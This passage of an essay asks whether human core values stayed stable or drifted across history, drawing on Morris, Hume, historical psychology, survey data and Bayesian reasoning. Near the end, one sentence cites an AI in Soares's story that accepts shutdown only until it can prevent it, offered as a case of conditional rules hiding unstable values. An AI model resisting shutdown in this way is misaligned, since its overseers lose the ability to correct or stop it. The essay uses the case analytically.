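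If Morris is right, the growth of human power did strain human values, and they changed. *Gilgamesh* and the *Iliad* both come from farming societies, whose values, Danaher says, are the most alien to our own on Morris's account. Yet modern readers can still follow Achilles. Either the difference in values is smaller than it looks, or people can understand motives despite a very large change in values.

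Morris himself grants that something stayed the same. He thinks biological evolution gave everyone a belief in fairness, justice, love and loyalty, but that people disagree wildly about what these words mean. Foragers think fairness means treating everyone alike, while Egyptian farmers under the pharaohs thought it meant treating people according to their differences. They saw the pharaoh as so different from other people that he was obviously a god.

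Morris cites Sarah Brosnan's experiments with capuchin monkeys as evidence that fairness is older than humanity. The monkeys exchanged pebbles for slices of cucumber, but when some began to get grapes for the same task, others refused their cucumber or threw it back at her. This evidence has become weaker since he wrote. In 2024 Oded Ritov and colleagues pooled the results of similar experiments on many species and found no good evidence that animals object to unequal treatment as such. The monkeys may have refused the cucumber simply because they were disappointed with it after seeing grapes.

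The claim that humans share a belief in fairness is better supported, but it does little to show whether values stayed stable. A Kalahari hunter and a pharaoh's steward could both sincerely demand fairness while disagreeing about whether one man should own a thousand others. Whether they differ in core values or only in how they apply them depends on how one distinguishes the two.

### Doubts about the three stages

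The book includes replies to Morris, one of them by Jonathan Spence, a historian of China. According to Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Spence complained of "a certain blandness" in a picture that gives no sense of what life in any of these societies was like. The classicist Richard Seaford objected that classical Athens, a democracy in the farming age, was too important to count as a minor exception. Morris answered that all scholarship simplifies and that the right question is how much a problem requires, but Pitetti thought Morris had simplified too much.

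Athens is a difficult case for Morris. He replies that its democracy was only for free men, many of whom owned slaves, and that the city lived partly by sea trade, which gave it more energy than its own fields could supply. In *Fueling Value Change*, Ranalli (2016) doubts that this energy had much influence on Athenian values. A trading city gives people room for ambition and needs laws that bind the powerful, so its social organisation could explain its values without reference to energy. Ranalli also denies that farming societies needed slavery, since not all of them practised it.

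Another problem is that the scheme leaves out herders. Ranalli points out that warlike herding peoples conquered and ruled farmers in Egypt, Mesopotamia, China, India and Persia. They valued toughness, loyalty and honour, and were much fonder of fighting than the farmers were. A farming society could therefore have at least two sets of values. The *Iliad* is mostly about warriors, so a reader who understands Achilles may still know little about what a Greek ploughman valued.

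This is hard to correct with the sources we have. Very few farmers could write before modern times. For early foragers, we have only archaeology, which rarely reveals values, and comparison with recent foragers, who have had contact with farmers and states. In the second book of the *Iliad*, a common soldier, Thersites, accuses Agamemnon of greed, much as Achilles has done. Odysseus beats him, and the army laughs and approves. This fits Morris's account of how farmers felt about rank, but the poet is our only source for the soldiers' reaction.

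Morris also chose which values to compare, concentrating on hierarchy and violence partly because they interested him, and said critics could test his theory by looking at others. Ranalli suggests security and autonomy, which foragers often had, peasants and lords traded off differently, and modern states let more people enjoy together. He also sees two opposed drives in every age, one to dominate others and one to resist being dominated. Achilles' quarrel with Agamemnon illustrates both. On this reading, a fortyfold growth in energy changed how far people could act on each drive and which one they praised, but removed neither.

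In her reply to Morris, *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (2015), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard separates the values a society holds, which she calls positive values, from real moral values, which people ought to hold. Farmers' approval of slavery is evidence of their positive values, but it does not show that slavery was ever right. Morris thinks this distinction is empty, because he recognises only the biological core and the form each society gives it.

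Korsgaard also suggests that the farming age may have been an aberration, in which powerful people spread ideas that distorted everyone's values. Morris finds it incredible that elites could have fooled nearly everybody for ten thousand years. He replies that farmers were shrewd and accepted hierarchy because experience had taught them that it worked.

If Korsgaard's suggestion is right, there could have been a kind of stability, since people might have kept the ability to recognise real moral values and used it again when conditions improved. But the first great increase in human power would also have corrupted the values people lived by for most of recorded history. Both sides accept that those values changed.

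### Measuring values in old texts

Morris relied on his own reading of a vast literature, and another scholar might have filled in the table differently. Researchers in a newer field, historical psychology, try to measure changes in values more systematically. In *Psychology as a Historical Science* (2021), Michael Muthukrishna, Joseph Henrich and Edward Slingerland describe texts, art and archaeological remains as a kind of fossil record of past minds.

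The simplest method is to count words from a list, as Alfano and colleagues did with ethnographies. Researchers can do the same with millions of books to see how often words like "obey" and "respect" appear each year, but the counts still do not distinguish praise from blame.

Word embeddings capture more of the context. A program learns from the text to represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Real vectors typically have a few hundred numbers, but a simplified version with three shows the idea.

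Suppose a researcher counts how often a word appears near "hunt", "child" and "suffer" in a fixed amount of text. The counts are (1, 4, 8) for "pity", (8, 1, 4) for "dog" in old books and (4, 7, 4) for "dog" in later books. The usual measure of similarity between two such vectors, the cosine, multiplies their matching numbers, adds up the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is √81, or 9, for all three vectors. The similarity between "pity" and "dog" is therefore (8 + 4 + 32)/81, or 0.54, in the old books and (4 + 28 + 32)/81, or 0.79, in the later ones.

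The similarity rose because dogs moved from the hunt into the family home, and writers mention them near children, whom they also pity. The rise alone doesn't show that people came to feel more pity for dogs, since "dog" appears near "suffer" equally often in both periods. To see whether attitudes had changed as well, the researcher would have to read some of the passages or compare "dog" with many other words for moral concern.

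Newer methods use language models to compare whole passages. In *Surveying the Dead Minds* (2024), Yuqi Chen, Sixuan Li, Ying Li and Mohammad Atari applied one of these methods to classical Chinese. They used a model to turn statements from a modern psychological questionnaire and passages from historical texts into vectors, then measured how similar the vectors were. A passage can score highly for respect for tradition without containing the word "tradition". But the questionnaire was written for people today, and it may not cover what mattered most to a Chinese official a thousand years ago. Vintage language models avoid some modern assumptions, but they have the problems of leakage and unrepresentative archives already described.

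Researchers can also have people label a sample of passages and train a program to label the rest. The labellers need to know the period well, since a reader who knows only modern usage may mistake a conventional courtesy for a sincere belief.

### What the texts show

In *Twentieth century morality* (2019), Melissa Wheeler, Melanie McGrath and Nick Haslam tracked how often 304 moral terms appeared in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. General moral words, such as "good" and "evil", and words about purity became much rarer until about 1980, then rebounded sharply. Words about loyalty to one's group became steadily more common throughout the century, and words about harm and care rose sharply after 1980. They found no consistent shift towards individualism.

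As human power grew enormously over these years, moral vocabulary did not move in any one direction. This fits poorly with both the idea that values stayed the same and any simple rule that more power changes them in a particular way.

The use of words about authority peaked around the late 1960s, when many people were rebelling against it. The standard dictionary of moral terms includes words for defying authority, such as "protest" and "riot", as well as words for obeying it. The peak may therefore show that people were arguing about authority more than usual, but it doesn't show which side was winning.

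Word frequencies can also be misleading when the mix of books changes. Eitan Pechenick, Christopher Danforth and Peter Dodds showed in 2015 that scientific writing takes up a growing share of Google Books, the collection that most of these studies use. Suppose moral words appear 400 times per million words in novels and 100 times per million in scientific works. If science grows from 10% of the text to 40%, the overall rate falls from 370 to 280, even though novelists and scientists each use moral words as often as before.

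This problem may affect a study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2021), who found that words such as "analysis" became more common in books after 1850 while words such as "feel" declined, and that both trends reversed in recent decades. They interpreted this as a shift in public interest from emotion towards reason and back. But academics often use the word "analysis", so changes in the share of academic writing could contribute to the pattern. Scheffer and colleagues did find a similar recent reversal in fiction, which the share of academic writing cannot explain.

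Embeddings have given clearer results about attitudes to particular groups. Nikhil Garg and colleagues (2018) trained them on a century of American text and checked them against the census. The embeddings' association of women with different occupations followed women's share of those jobs fairly closely, which is good evidence that the method measures something real. Around 1910, the adjectives closest to Chinese surnames included "barbaric" and "irresponsible". By 1990 they included "inhibited" and "haughty", still unflattering but much less hostile.

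Not all biases faded in this way. Tessa Charlesworth and colleagues (2021) found similar gender stereotypes in texts from different periods, and in texts for children and for adults. Other researchers found that word embeddings tend to place common words closer to pleasant ones, so a social group may seem to become better liked just because people write about it more.

The most direct evidence about scope comes from *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals, and the environment* (2023). Stefan Leach, Andrew Kitchin and Robbie Sutton measured how closely words for moral concern were associated with words for people, animals and the environment in books from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. All three associations grew stronger, which the researchers take as support for the idea that the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people think matter, has been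 expanding.

Books can express more concern without people acting on it. People also raised and killed far more animals for food over these two centuries, and a writer who condemns factory farming strengthens the association between animals and cruelty because the cruelty exists. Still, an expanding circle of concern fits other evidence, such as the abolition of slavery. Readers of Homer could easily miss this change, because they can see whom Achilles loves without noticing how many people his concern leaves out.

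Almost all of these studies stop well short of antiquity. Nicolas Baumard and colleagues (2022), in *The cultural evolution of love in literary history*, went back 3,800 years, nearly to the oldest versions of *Gilgamesh*. They built a database of literary fiction from 77 historical periods in 19 regions, from the Bronze Age to early modern times, and recorded how large a part love played in the stories. Romantic elements increased across Europe and Asia over the past thousand years, as they had earlier in ancient Greece, Rome and classical India. Love was more prominent in fiction from more economically developed periods.

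Wealth and love stories might both depend on something else, so Baumard and colleagues looked for a case in which wealth changed for an unrelated reason. They used the heavy plough, which spread through medieval Europe and made some soils much more productive than others. They compared regions that gained a lot from the plough with regions that gained little, before and after it arrived. The results were consistent with their hypothesis that prosperity encouraged writing about love.

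These changes all took place within Morris's farming age, so farmers' values were less uniform than his table suggests. Love was in the literature from early on, but it became more prominent, at least among people with the money and leisure to enjoy fiction. This looks like an increase in the weight given to love, which was already in the repertoire.

Economic conditions can also move values in the other direction. Max Winkler used a word list to measure how strict social norms were in American newspapers from 1840 onwards. Norms loosened over the long run but tightened during downturns. Within the same newspapers, a 1% rise in unemployment was associated with an increase in strictness of about 6% of a standard deviation. The effect is small, but it suggests that some values respond to circumstances and can change back.

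### Surveys since 1981

Surveys avoid many of the problems of old texts because researchers can ask people directly what they value, including people who never write books. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected between 1981 and 2022. They found that countries' values had moved apart. The differences grew most for values concerning tolerance and self-expression, such as accepting homosexuality, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

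Morris's theory implies that values would converge as more countries industrialised. His supporters could reply that Western countries changed first and others will follow, so the gap would widen before it closed. Forty years is too short to rule this out. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the period, as Morris would expect. But neighbouring countries' values became more alike over time, which suggests that shared regional culture is also becoming more important.

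These results also show that values can change a lot while people still understand each other. A Swede and a Nigerian may disagree more about homosexuality than their grandparents did, yet each can probably describe the other's reasons.

It is less clear whether individuals change their values or each generation grows up with different ones. Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the World Values Survey, thought that people form their basic values when young, so societies change mainly as older people die and younger people replace them. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) followed the same Americans over several years and found that most of their attitudes were fairly settled, although people did update their views on some prominent public issues.

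### Marriage rules and kinship

Some changes in values may have begun long before fossil fuels and helped bring about the industrial age. Jonathan Schulz, Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2019) argued this in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*. Before Christianity, many Europeans lived in dense networks of relatives who owned property together and often married their cousins. The Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, forbade polygamy and marriage between relatives. By the eleventh century it banned marriage even between sixth cousins, though in 1215 it relaxed the limit to third cousins.

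According to Schulz and Henrich, forbidding people to marry relatives slowly broke up old kin networks, and people came to depend more on strangers, whom they met through guilds, monasteries, universities and towns. Over generations they became more individualistic, less conformist, and more willing to trust strangers and treat them fairly.

To test this, the researchers used the spread of bishoprics to estimate how long each region had lived under the Western Church between about 500 and 1500. Longer exposure went with weaker kinship ties and higher scores for individualism, trust and fairness towards strangers, both across countries and across regions within Europe. The researchers also examined behaviour, using parking fines that United Nations diplomats in New York did not have to pay until 2002. Diplomats from countries where cousin marriage was more common left more fines unpaid.

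Regions that had bishops early also differed in other ways, such as their trade, towns and Roman past. Schulz and colleagues controlled for many of these differences and found similar patterns among immigrants' children raised in the same European countries. This makes their argument more plausible, but a written ban does not show how many villagers obeyed it. Wealthy couples could also often get exemptions.

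If the kinship thesis is right, changes in values also contributed to the growth of human power. Henrich argued in a 2020 book that people who cooperated readily with strangers built the markets and institutions that made modern Europe rich. Ranalli makes a similar argument about Morris's own examples, saying that the egalitarian ideas of the Reformation and the Enlightenment both suited industrial society and hastened it. There is some evidence that the values changed first. Mauricio Martins and Nicolas Baumard (2020) found that words about cooperation became more common relative to words about dominance in English and French fiction before the democratic revolutions in those countries.

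The change Schulz and Henrich describe is mostly in the scope and weight of existing values. Medieval villagers already valued trust and fairness, but they began extending them to people outside the family and giving less weight to the claims of cousins. Homer's warriors also had duties to strangers, whom they received as guests, but these duties came from bonds between particular households rather than from a rule for dealing with everybody.

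### Weak selection and cultural drift

Morris and Henrich both rely on selection among cultures, in which cultures with useful values spread at the expense of others. Robin Hanson agrees that this happened in the past but thinks it has largely stopped. In *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems* (2015), he accepted Morris's account of foragers and farmers. Both lived close to starvation, so a small disadvantage could destroy a group, and both ways of life lasted hundreds of generations or more. The industrial age has lasted fewer than a dozen generations. Most people today are rich enough to survive with almost any values, and the wars of the industrial age, though terrible, have been too rare to eliminate many cultures.

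Hanson also pointed to the low birth rates of industrial societies, which are hard to explain if values are adapted for survival. He explained modern values as a return to forager habits as people grow richer, an explanation Sotala also cites. On this account, values would change, but the way people adjust them to wealth would stay the same. Hanson cited studies in which the same individuals change as they get richer, but the findings of Inglehart and of Kiley and Vaisey suggest that much of the change comes from new generations instead.

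Hanson later became more worried. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), an essay for the magazine *Quillette*, he argued that cultures, like species, stay adapted only if there are many of them and selection removes the failures quickly enough. A few centuries ago the world had many small peasant cultures, constantly tested by famine, disease and war. Today people share a few very large cultures, which are rich and mostly peaceful, while social movements change their values faster than ever. Nothing reliably removes the harmful changes, so they accumulate. He uses "drift" in a narrower sense than value drift, to mean change that selection does not correct.

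A simple model shows why weak selection matters. Suppose a culture's values shift at random each generation, typically by one unit, away from or back towards the values that would best serve its survival. Without selection, the typical distance from those values after *n* generations is √*n*, which is 3 units after nine generations and 10 after a hundred. If selection removes a fifth of the existing distance before each shift, the typical distance levels off at 1/√(1 − 0.8²), or about 1.7 units.

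The model is too simple to show how far modern values have drifted, because nobody knows the size of the steps or which values would serve survival best. Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. If it continues, he expects modern societies to shrink and insular, high-fertility groups such as the Amish to replace them. Selection would then be acting on values again, after a long delay.

Jackson and Medvedev's results fit only part of Hanson's argument. Hanson thinks the world's cultures are merging, but Jackson and Medvedev found in surveys that national values had moved apart. He could answer that countries have still become more alike in schooling, careers and small families, and that these matter more for survival than opinions about homosexuality. But if cultures are diverging in important ways, selection has more variation to act on than he fears.

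Korsgaard's distinction can also be used against Hanson's idea of a harmful change. Values that help a culture survive are not necessarily values people ought to hold, and on Morris's account selection favoured slavery for thousands of years. Some of what Hanson calls drift might be people using their wealth to live by better values than their ancestors could. Even so, his argument directly challenges the idea that growing power leaves values unchanged, because people who can survive with almost any values have fewer practical reasons to keep the ones they have.

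## Which changes count as a change of core values

Ian Morris and Kaj Sotala could agree on the historical facts and still disagree about whether human values changed, because they would be defining core values differently. Morris sees a fundamental change in the shift from farmers who praised hierarchy to industrial workers who disliked it. Sotala could answer that both groups wanted respect and security but had learned different ways of getting them.

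People can come to behave differently because of a change in their beliefs or circumstances, in which values they hold (their repertoire), in the weight they give each value, or in whose interests a value covers (its scope). The last three are all value drift, but people disagree about which of them count as changes of core values.

### A raid and a treaty

Suppose a chief must choose between raiding a neighbouring people and making a treaty with them. He cares about glory, the safety of his kin and the welfare of strangers. On a scale from 0 to 10, a raid scores 9 for glory, 5 for kin safety and 0 for strangers' welfare, while a treaty scores 3, 6 and 8. The overall appeal of each option is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight he gives that value.

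If his weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the raid scores (0.6 × 9) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.1 × 0), or 6.9, and the treaty scores 4.4, so he raids. For a descendant with weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the raid scores 2.9 and the treaty 6.7. The two have the same repertoire and can understand each other, because each cares at least a little about everything the other cares about, but they make opposite choices.

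Other changes could have moved the chief towards a treaty. Each row of the table starts from his original weights and scores and changes one thing.

| What changes | Raid | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Circumstances: the neighbours build walls, so a raid scores only 2 for glory and 1 for kin safety | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Weights: they become 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Scope: he counts the neighbours as kin, so their welfare has a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
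| Repertoire: he stops valuing glory | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Suppose a chief who raids his neighbours for glory comes to count them as kin. He still raids them because he loves glory too much, but a slightly less ambitious chief would have switched to treaties. A historian who knows only that raids gave way to treaties therefore can't tell what changed. The chief's other choices would help the historian find out. A chief who stopped only because his neighbours had walls would still raid a distant people who had none. A chief who stopped caring about glory altogether would also lose interest in winning chariot races, which bring glory without hurting strangers.

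A historian still cannot work out the weights from choices alone. A weight of 0.6 on glory and a score of 9 add 5.4 to the raid's total, but so do a weight of 0.9 and a score of 6. To tell these cases apart, the historian needs independent evidence of how much glory people expected from a raid. Many arguments about whether values changed are about whether to attribute a difference in choices to the weights or the scores.

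### The case for beliefs and circumstances

Hume's *A Dialogue* makes the classic case for attributing most differences to the scores. A traveller, Palamedes, describes a country where everyone admires Alcheic, a man who married his sister, courted a male student, killed his own child and helped to stab a friend who had once saved his life. The narrator protests that such manners are hardly compatible with human nature. Palamedes then reveals that he has been describing the ancient Athenians, with the murder of Julius Caesar added.

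The narrator answers that the Rhine and the Rhone rise in the same mountain and gravity moves them both, but the Rhine flows north and the Rhone south because the ground slopes differently. He suggests that an Athenian father who had killed his newborn would say he did it out of love, because the poverty the child would inherit was worse than death. On this view, people reason about morals from the same principles but often reach different conclusions.

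Hume thought that people praise a quality only if it is useful or agreeable, either to the person who has it or to others. He allowed that accidents can make any of these four sources of moral feeling "flow with greater abundance" at one time than at another. War makes courage more useful, for example, so people at war admire it more. As in his essay on liberty and necessity, he thought the constant part of human nature was mostly its range of motives and feelings.

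Hume also made an exception for people under the influence of religious superstition or philosophical enthusiasm. Palamedes mentions the Greek philosopher Diogenes, who practised hardship so that nothing could hurt him, and the French thinker Blaise Pascal, who sought out suffering for its own sake and tried to be indifferent to his closest relatives. People admired both. The narrator replies that an experiment that works in air may fail in a vacuum, and that nobody can predict what will please such people. The exception is large, because Hume has Palamedes say that modern religion governs people's whole conduct.

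According to Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, the psychologist Karl Duncker asked in 1939 whether people who judge a practice differently are judging the same thing, a question that evidence might answer. In biblical times people usually borrowed money out of desperate need, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting them. Under capitalism, many borrowers use loans to make a profit, and interest gives the lender a share of it. Duncker concluded that the meaning of money-lending had changed, but people's view of exploitation had not. The psychologist Solomon Asch later argued that a basic difference in values would require people to judge "the identical situation" in opposite ways.

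Ragsdale asked people to explain values they had ranked in a survey, and found that the "equality" one person ranked first was very different from the "equality" another ranked last. This is a problem for surveys like Schwartz's, because two countries may mean different things by equality whether they rank it differently or the same.

Duncker's approach works only if researchers can describe what an act means to people without including how much they value its effects. Otherwise, every disagreement about an act will count as a difference in its meaning, and no evidence could show his claim to be false.

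The philosopher James Rachels used a simpler example, in which people refuse to eat cows because they believe that human souls live in them. According to the lecture notes *Rachels, Ch 2*, he saw their disagreement with people who eat cows as one about beliefs. People who eat cows would also refuse to eat their grandmother, but they don't believe that her soul could be in a cow.

Rachels also discussed infanticide among the Inuit. The explorer Knud Rasmussen met an Inuit woman who had borne 20 children and killed 10 of them at birth. Rachels argued that the Inuit cared about their children but had little food, and that a mother could carry only one infant at a time. Fitzpatrick (2014) states this explanation more generally in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*: people who allow killing only in extreme circumstances will allow more of it where circumstances are harsher.

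Inuit parents killed girls more often than boys. Rachels explained this by the need for hunters, who were men and often died young. He may have been right, but parents who simply valued sons more than daughters would have done the same.

### The case for basic disagreement

Some philosophers have looked for moral disagreements that beliefs and circumstances cannot explain, to test moral realism, the view that moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone thinks. Many realists expect that people would mostly agree if they were rational, impartial and fully informed. A disagreement that would survive those conditions is also good evidence that two groups have different values.

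Richard Brandt studied the Hopi of Arizona for a book published in 1954. Hopi children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived long. One man told Brandt that nobody objected. According to the philosophers Doris and Stich, Brandt checked whether different beliefs about animals could explain this. His informants did not think that birds felt no pain, or that animals were rewarded after death. They even regarded animals as closer to humans than the average white American did. Brandt concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude". This looks like a difference in the scope or weight of their concern about suffering, since the Hopi knew what suffering was and did not want it for themselves.

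The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams used Duncker's idea against Brandt. She argued that every practice has a meaning specific to its culture, so an outsider cannot be sure that two peoples are judging the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* replies that if this were true, nobody could show that two peoples agree either. The reply seems right. If Moody-Adams's doubt ruled out evidence of different values, a modern reader's understanding of Achilles could not be evidence of shared ones either.

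In 2008 John Doris and Alexandra Plakias based a similar case on cultures of honour, in which a man who ignores an insult looks weak and invites more trouble. Their main evidence came from Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who compared white American southerners and northerners. Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from an invented job applicant. In one version he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée, and in the other he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 employers who replied, southerners were more sympathetic than northerners to the killer, but the two groups responded similarly to the thief.

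In another experiment, a researcher's assistant bumped into male students in a corridor and insulted them. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose more than twice as much in the insulted southerners as in the insulted northerners. The insulted southerners' testosterone also rose more.

Nisbett and Cohen traced the southern attitude to insults to herders from remote parts of Britain, whose animals were easy to steal and who could not rely on the state to punish thieves. Herding has since almost disappeared from the South, and the police are widely available. Doris and Stich therefore think that today's northerners and southerners apply different values to similar economic conditions. Both groups understand what an insult is, and most northerners can easily see why a southerner might hit someone for insulting his fiancée. The difference in values thus persists despite nearly perfect understanding.

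Fitzpatrick reports that several philosophers questioned how deep the difference goes, suggesting that southerners may just forgive violence more readily or disapprove of it less strongly. But this would still be a difference in how they weigh values. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* describes honour as a system for regulating competitions for prestige and finds its norms radically different from liberal ones. This account fits Achilles, whose prize showed his rank, better than a theory about protecting livestock does.

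Doris and Plakias also cited a study in which Chinese and American students read about officials who frame an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. The Americans tended to call this wrong, while the Chinese students tended to call it right and to blame the townspeople for what happened to the man. Both groups answered factual questions similarly, including whether he would suffer. Fitzpatrick points out that both groups seem to value individual liberty and community harmony but trade them off differently.

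This looks much like the case of the chief and his descendant, but not all moral differences fit their arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites a study in the Mexican state of Chiapas, where rural Maya judged a harmful act no worse than a failure to act that led to the same harm. Urban Maya nearby judged the act substantially worse. The chief's scores can't represent this difference because they cover only results, not how a harm comes about.

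### Slavery as a hard test

People in most farming societies accepted slavery, and people almost everywhere now condemn it. The most reassuring explanation is that slaveholders would have condemned it by their own values if they hadn't held false beliefs or lived in economies that relied on forced labour. This explanation has some support, because people who made excuses for slavery seem to have accepted that it needed one. Aristotle argued that some people were slaves by nature, and American slaveholders claimed that the people they enslaved were better off.

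The explanation does not fit Homer well. In the sixth book of the *Iliad*, the Trojan prince Hector tells his wife that, of all that will follow the fall of Troy, he is most troubled by the thought of a Greek leading her away in tears, to weave and carry water for someone else. Later, Briseis mourns the husband whom Achilles killed and three brothers who died on the same day. Homer's audience already knew that captives suffer and that war could make anyone a captive.

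Hector dreads that his wife will be enslaved, but he keeps enslaved women in his own household. This suggests that he differs from a modern reader mainly in whose enslavement troubles him. Abolitionists tried to extend an existing value to more people. In 1787 Josiah Wedgwood, a potter who supported their campaign, produced a medallion showing a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?"

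The change can also look like a shift in how much weight people give each value. A slaveholder might care a little about the people he owned and much more about wealth and rank, and caring that little is hard to tell apart from excluding them altogether. There is also a case that people came to hold different values. Many people today would object to owning someone even if they could guarantee that person a comfortable life. They seem to want freedom or equality for everyone for its own sake, and it isn't obvious that Hector wanted this for anyone outside his own circle.

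Hume barely considers slavery in his dialogue. He describes a lawsuit to show how secluded respectable Greek women were. The orator Demosthenes had to prove that a woman was living with her brother, but so few people saw her that he could only cite her doctor and call for her female slaves "to be put to the question", which meant torturing them. Hume comments only on how reserved Greek manners were. His account of morality refers to qualities that are useful or agreeable to others, but it does not specify who counts among those others.

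### Values with conditions built in

Someone who thinks values stayed stable can reply that people inherit conditional rules as well as fixed wants. One proposal from discussions of AI alignment would count a rule such as "give group cohesion more weight if your society was in danger while you were growing up" as a human value. People who grew up in war and people who grew up in peace would then give group cohesion different weights but share the same rule. Hume's remark about courage in wartime and Sotala's account of family size among foragers and farmers are early versions of this idea.

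A simplified rule shows how this could work as an explanation. If the weight of cohesion is 0.2 + 0.3*T*, where *T* is the level of threat from 0 (complete safety) to 1 (extreme danger), the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5 as the threat grows. It should return to 0.2 once the danger has passed, and if it stays at 0.5, the rule is wrong. Winkler's finding that American norms tightened in downturns is a partial example.

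Honour in the South fits such a rule less well. If people prize a reputation for retaliation only when nobody else will protect their property, southerners should have stopped prizing it once police became common. A defender of the rule could add that parents pass on the lessons of harder times. This addition is reasonable, since there is some evidence that child-rearing helps preserve honour culture, but it also makes the rule harder to refute.

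The claim that core values stayed the same can't be refuted if its defenders can keep adding to the rule that links values to circumstances. No two periods have exactly the same circumstances, so for any history of changing weights, someone can write a rule that matches each set of circumstances to the weights people had at the time. For example, a defender might explain the rejection of slavery with the rule that people reject forced labour when they have plenty of energy from fossil fuels. But Germany was an industrial country when it put millions of foreigners to forced labour during the Second World War. The defender could then add an exception for total war, and another for the next counterexample.

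Conditional rules are useful explanations when someone states the condition before looking at the outcome and measures it separately from the values. But even a well-tested rule may not be very reassuring. If the AI in Soares's story had always followed the rule of accepting shutdown only until it was able to prevent it, its values would count as perfectly stable under this definition.

### What would count as drift

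For each definition of core values, the table gives an observation that would count as drift and how the change in attitudes to slavery would look under that definition.

| Core values consist of | What would count as drift | Slavery |
|---|---|---|
| Repertoire only | People start or stop wanting something for its own sake | Little drift, unless universal freedom or equality is a new value |
| Repertoire and weights | People with the same beliefs and circumstances as before settle a conflict between two values differently | Probably some drift |
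| Repertoire, weights and scope | People who always knew that a group suffered begin or cease to treat its suffering as a reason to act | Clear drift |
| Conditional rules | A condition returns, and people respond differently from before | Depends on the rule, which someone has to state first |

The case for stability is strongest if core values are only a repertoire, meaning the set of things people care about, regardless of how much weight they give each one. Even the disputes over honour and the framed man are mostly about how much familiar things matter. But under that definition the raiding chief and his treaty-making descendant have the same core values, even though the difference between them would matter to their neighbours.

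To apply Sotala's distinction between deep values and learned strategies, we would instead need to see whether people still value a strategy for its own sake once they know they no longer need it. Suppose his tribal warrior had love, respect and power in a peaceful society for many years, knew that he no longer had to fight for them, and still thought valour in battle the finest thing in life. He would then value valour for its own sake. Honour culture survived in the South long after herding declined, which is modest evidence that learned strategies can become values in this way.

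## How much understanding proves about stability

Once we have settled what counts as a core value, we can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, to work out how much an intelligible old story should raise our confidence that such values lasted. The rule multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

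For example, suppose someone thinks there's an even chance that it rained last night, so the odds are 1 to 1. In the morning the pavement is wet. Rain always wets it, but so does a cleaning lorry that comes on one dry night in ten. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.1, or 10, so the odds of rain become 10 to 1, a probability of 10/11, or 91%. If the lorry came every night, the pavement would be wet whether or not it rained, so the ratio would be 1 and the wet pavement would be no evidence of rain.

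The same calculation applies to old stories, with stable values in place of rain. Nobody has measured the probabilities, so these figures are only illustrations. Suppose a reader would find a text intelligible with probability 0.95 if values had stayed stable and 0.8 if they had drifted. The ratio is 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19. If the reader starts out 50% confident that values stayed stable, understanding the text raises that to 1.19/2.19, or about 54%.

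Suppose a blind prediction about a past society has an 80% chance of succeeding if values stayed stable and a 20% chance if they drifted. A success is four times as likely under stability, so it raises belief in stability from 50% to 80%. Understanding a text is even more likely under stability than a successful prediction is, but it is much weaker evidence because it is nearly as likely under drift.

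### Why drifted values would still seem familiar

Readers charitably adjust their interpretation until a character makes sense, and copyists and publishers tend to pass on works that people can follow. Both make understanding more likely even if values drifted, which supports a probability as high as 0.8.

Suppose an ancient society produced 600 works, and values have since drifted so that a modern reader can follow only 200 of them straight away. Charitable reinterpretation makes sense of another 200, leaving 200 baffling. Copyists, teachers and publishers then pass on half of the intelligible works but only a quarter of the baffling ones. That leaves 200 intelligible works and 50 baffling ones, so readers can follow 80% of what they see. If values had stayed stable and readers could follow 480 of the 600 works straight away, the same steps would leave 270 intelligible works out of 285,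 or about 95%.

| | Intelligible if values stayed stable | Intelligible if values drifted | Belief in stability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first reading | 80% | 33% | 71% |
| After charitable reinterpretation | 90% | 67% | 57% |
| After selection of works as well | 95% | 80% | 54% |

Defenders of the argument can point out that people understand many old texts. If ten texts were independent pieces of evidence, their ratios would multiply to about 5.6, and belief would reach 85%. But the same readers interpret all ten with the same habits, so the texts are far from independent. The count also has to include texts that readers can't follow. Each of those has a ratio of 0.05/0.2, or 0.25, so nine intelligible texts and one baffling one would bring belief back to about 54%.

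An easy blind prediction also proves little. Sznycer and Patrick's raters got many comparisons right that almost any society would agree on. If such a guess would succeed with probability 0.7 even if values had drifted, a success raises belief in stability only from 50% to 53%. The raters' disagreement with Tang law about killing a slave is more informative. With the original probabilities of success, 0.8 under stability and 0.2 under drift, one failed prediction lowers belief in stability from 50% to 20%.

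The ratio also depends on what has to stay stable. Our ability to understand people of other eras is some evidence that the repertoire of values stayed stable, but almost no evidence that the weights people give those values did, since readers would understand Achilles about as well if the weights had changed.

### Judges who have drifted too

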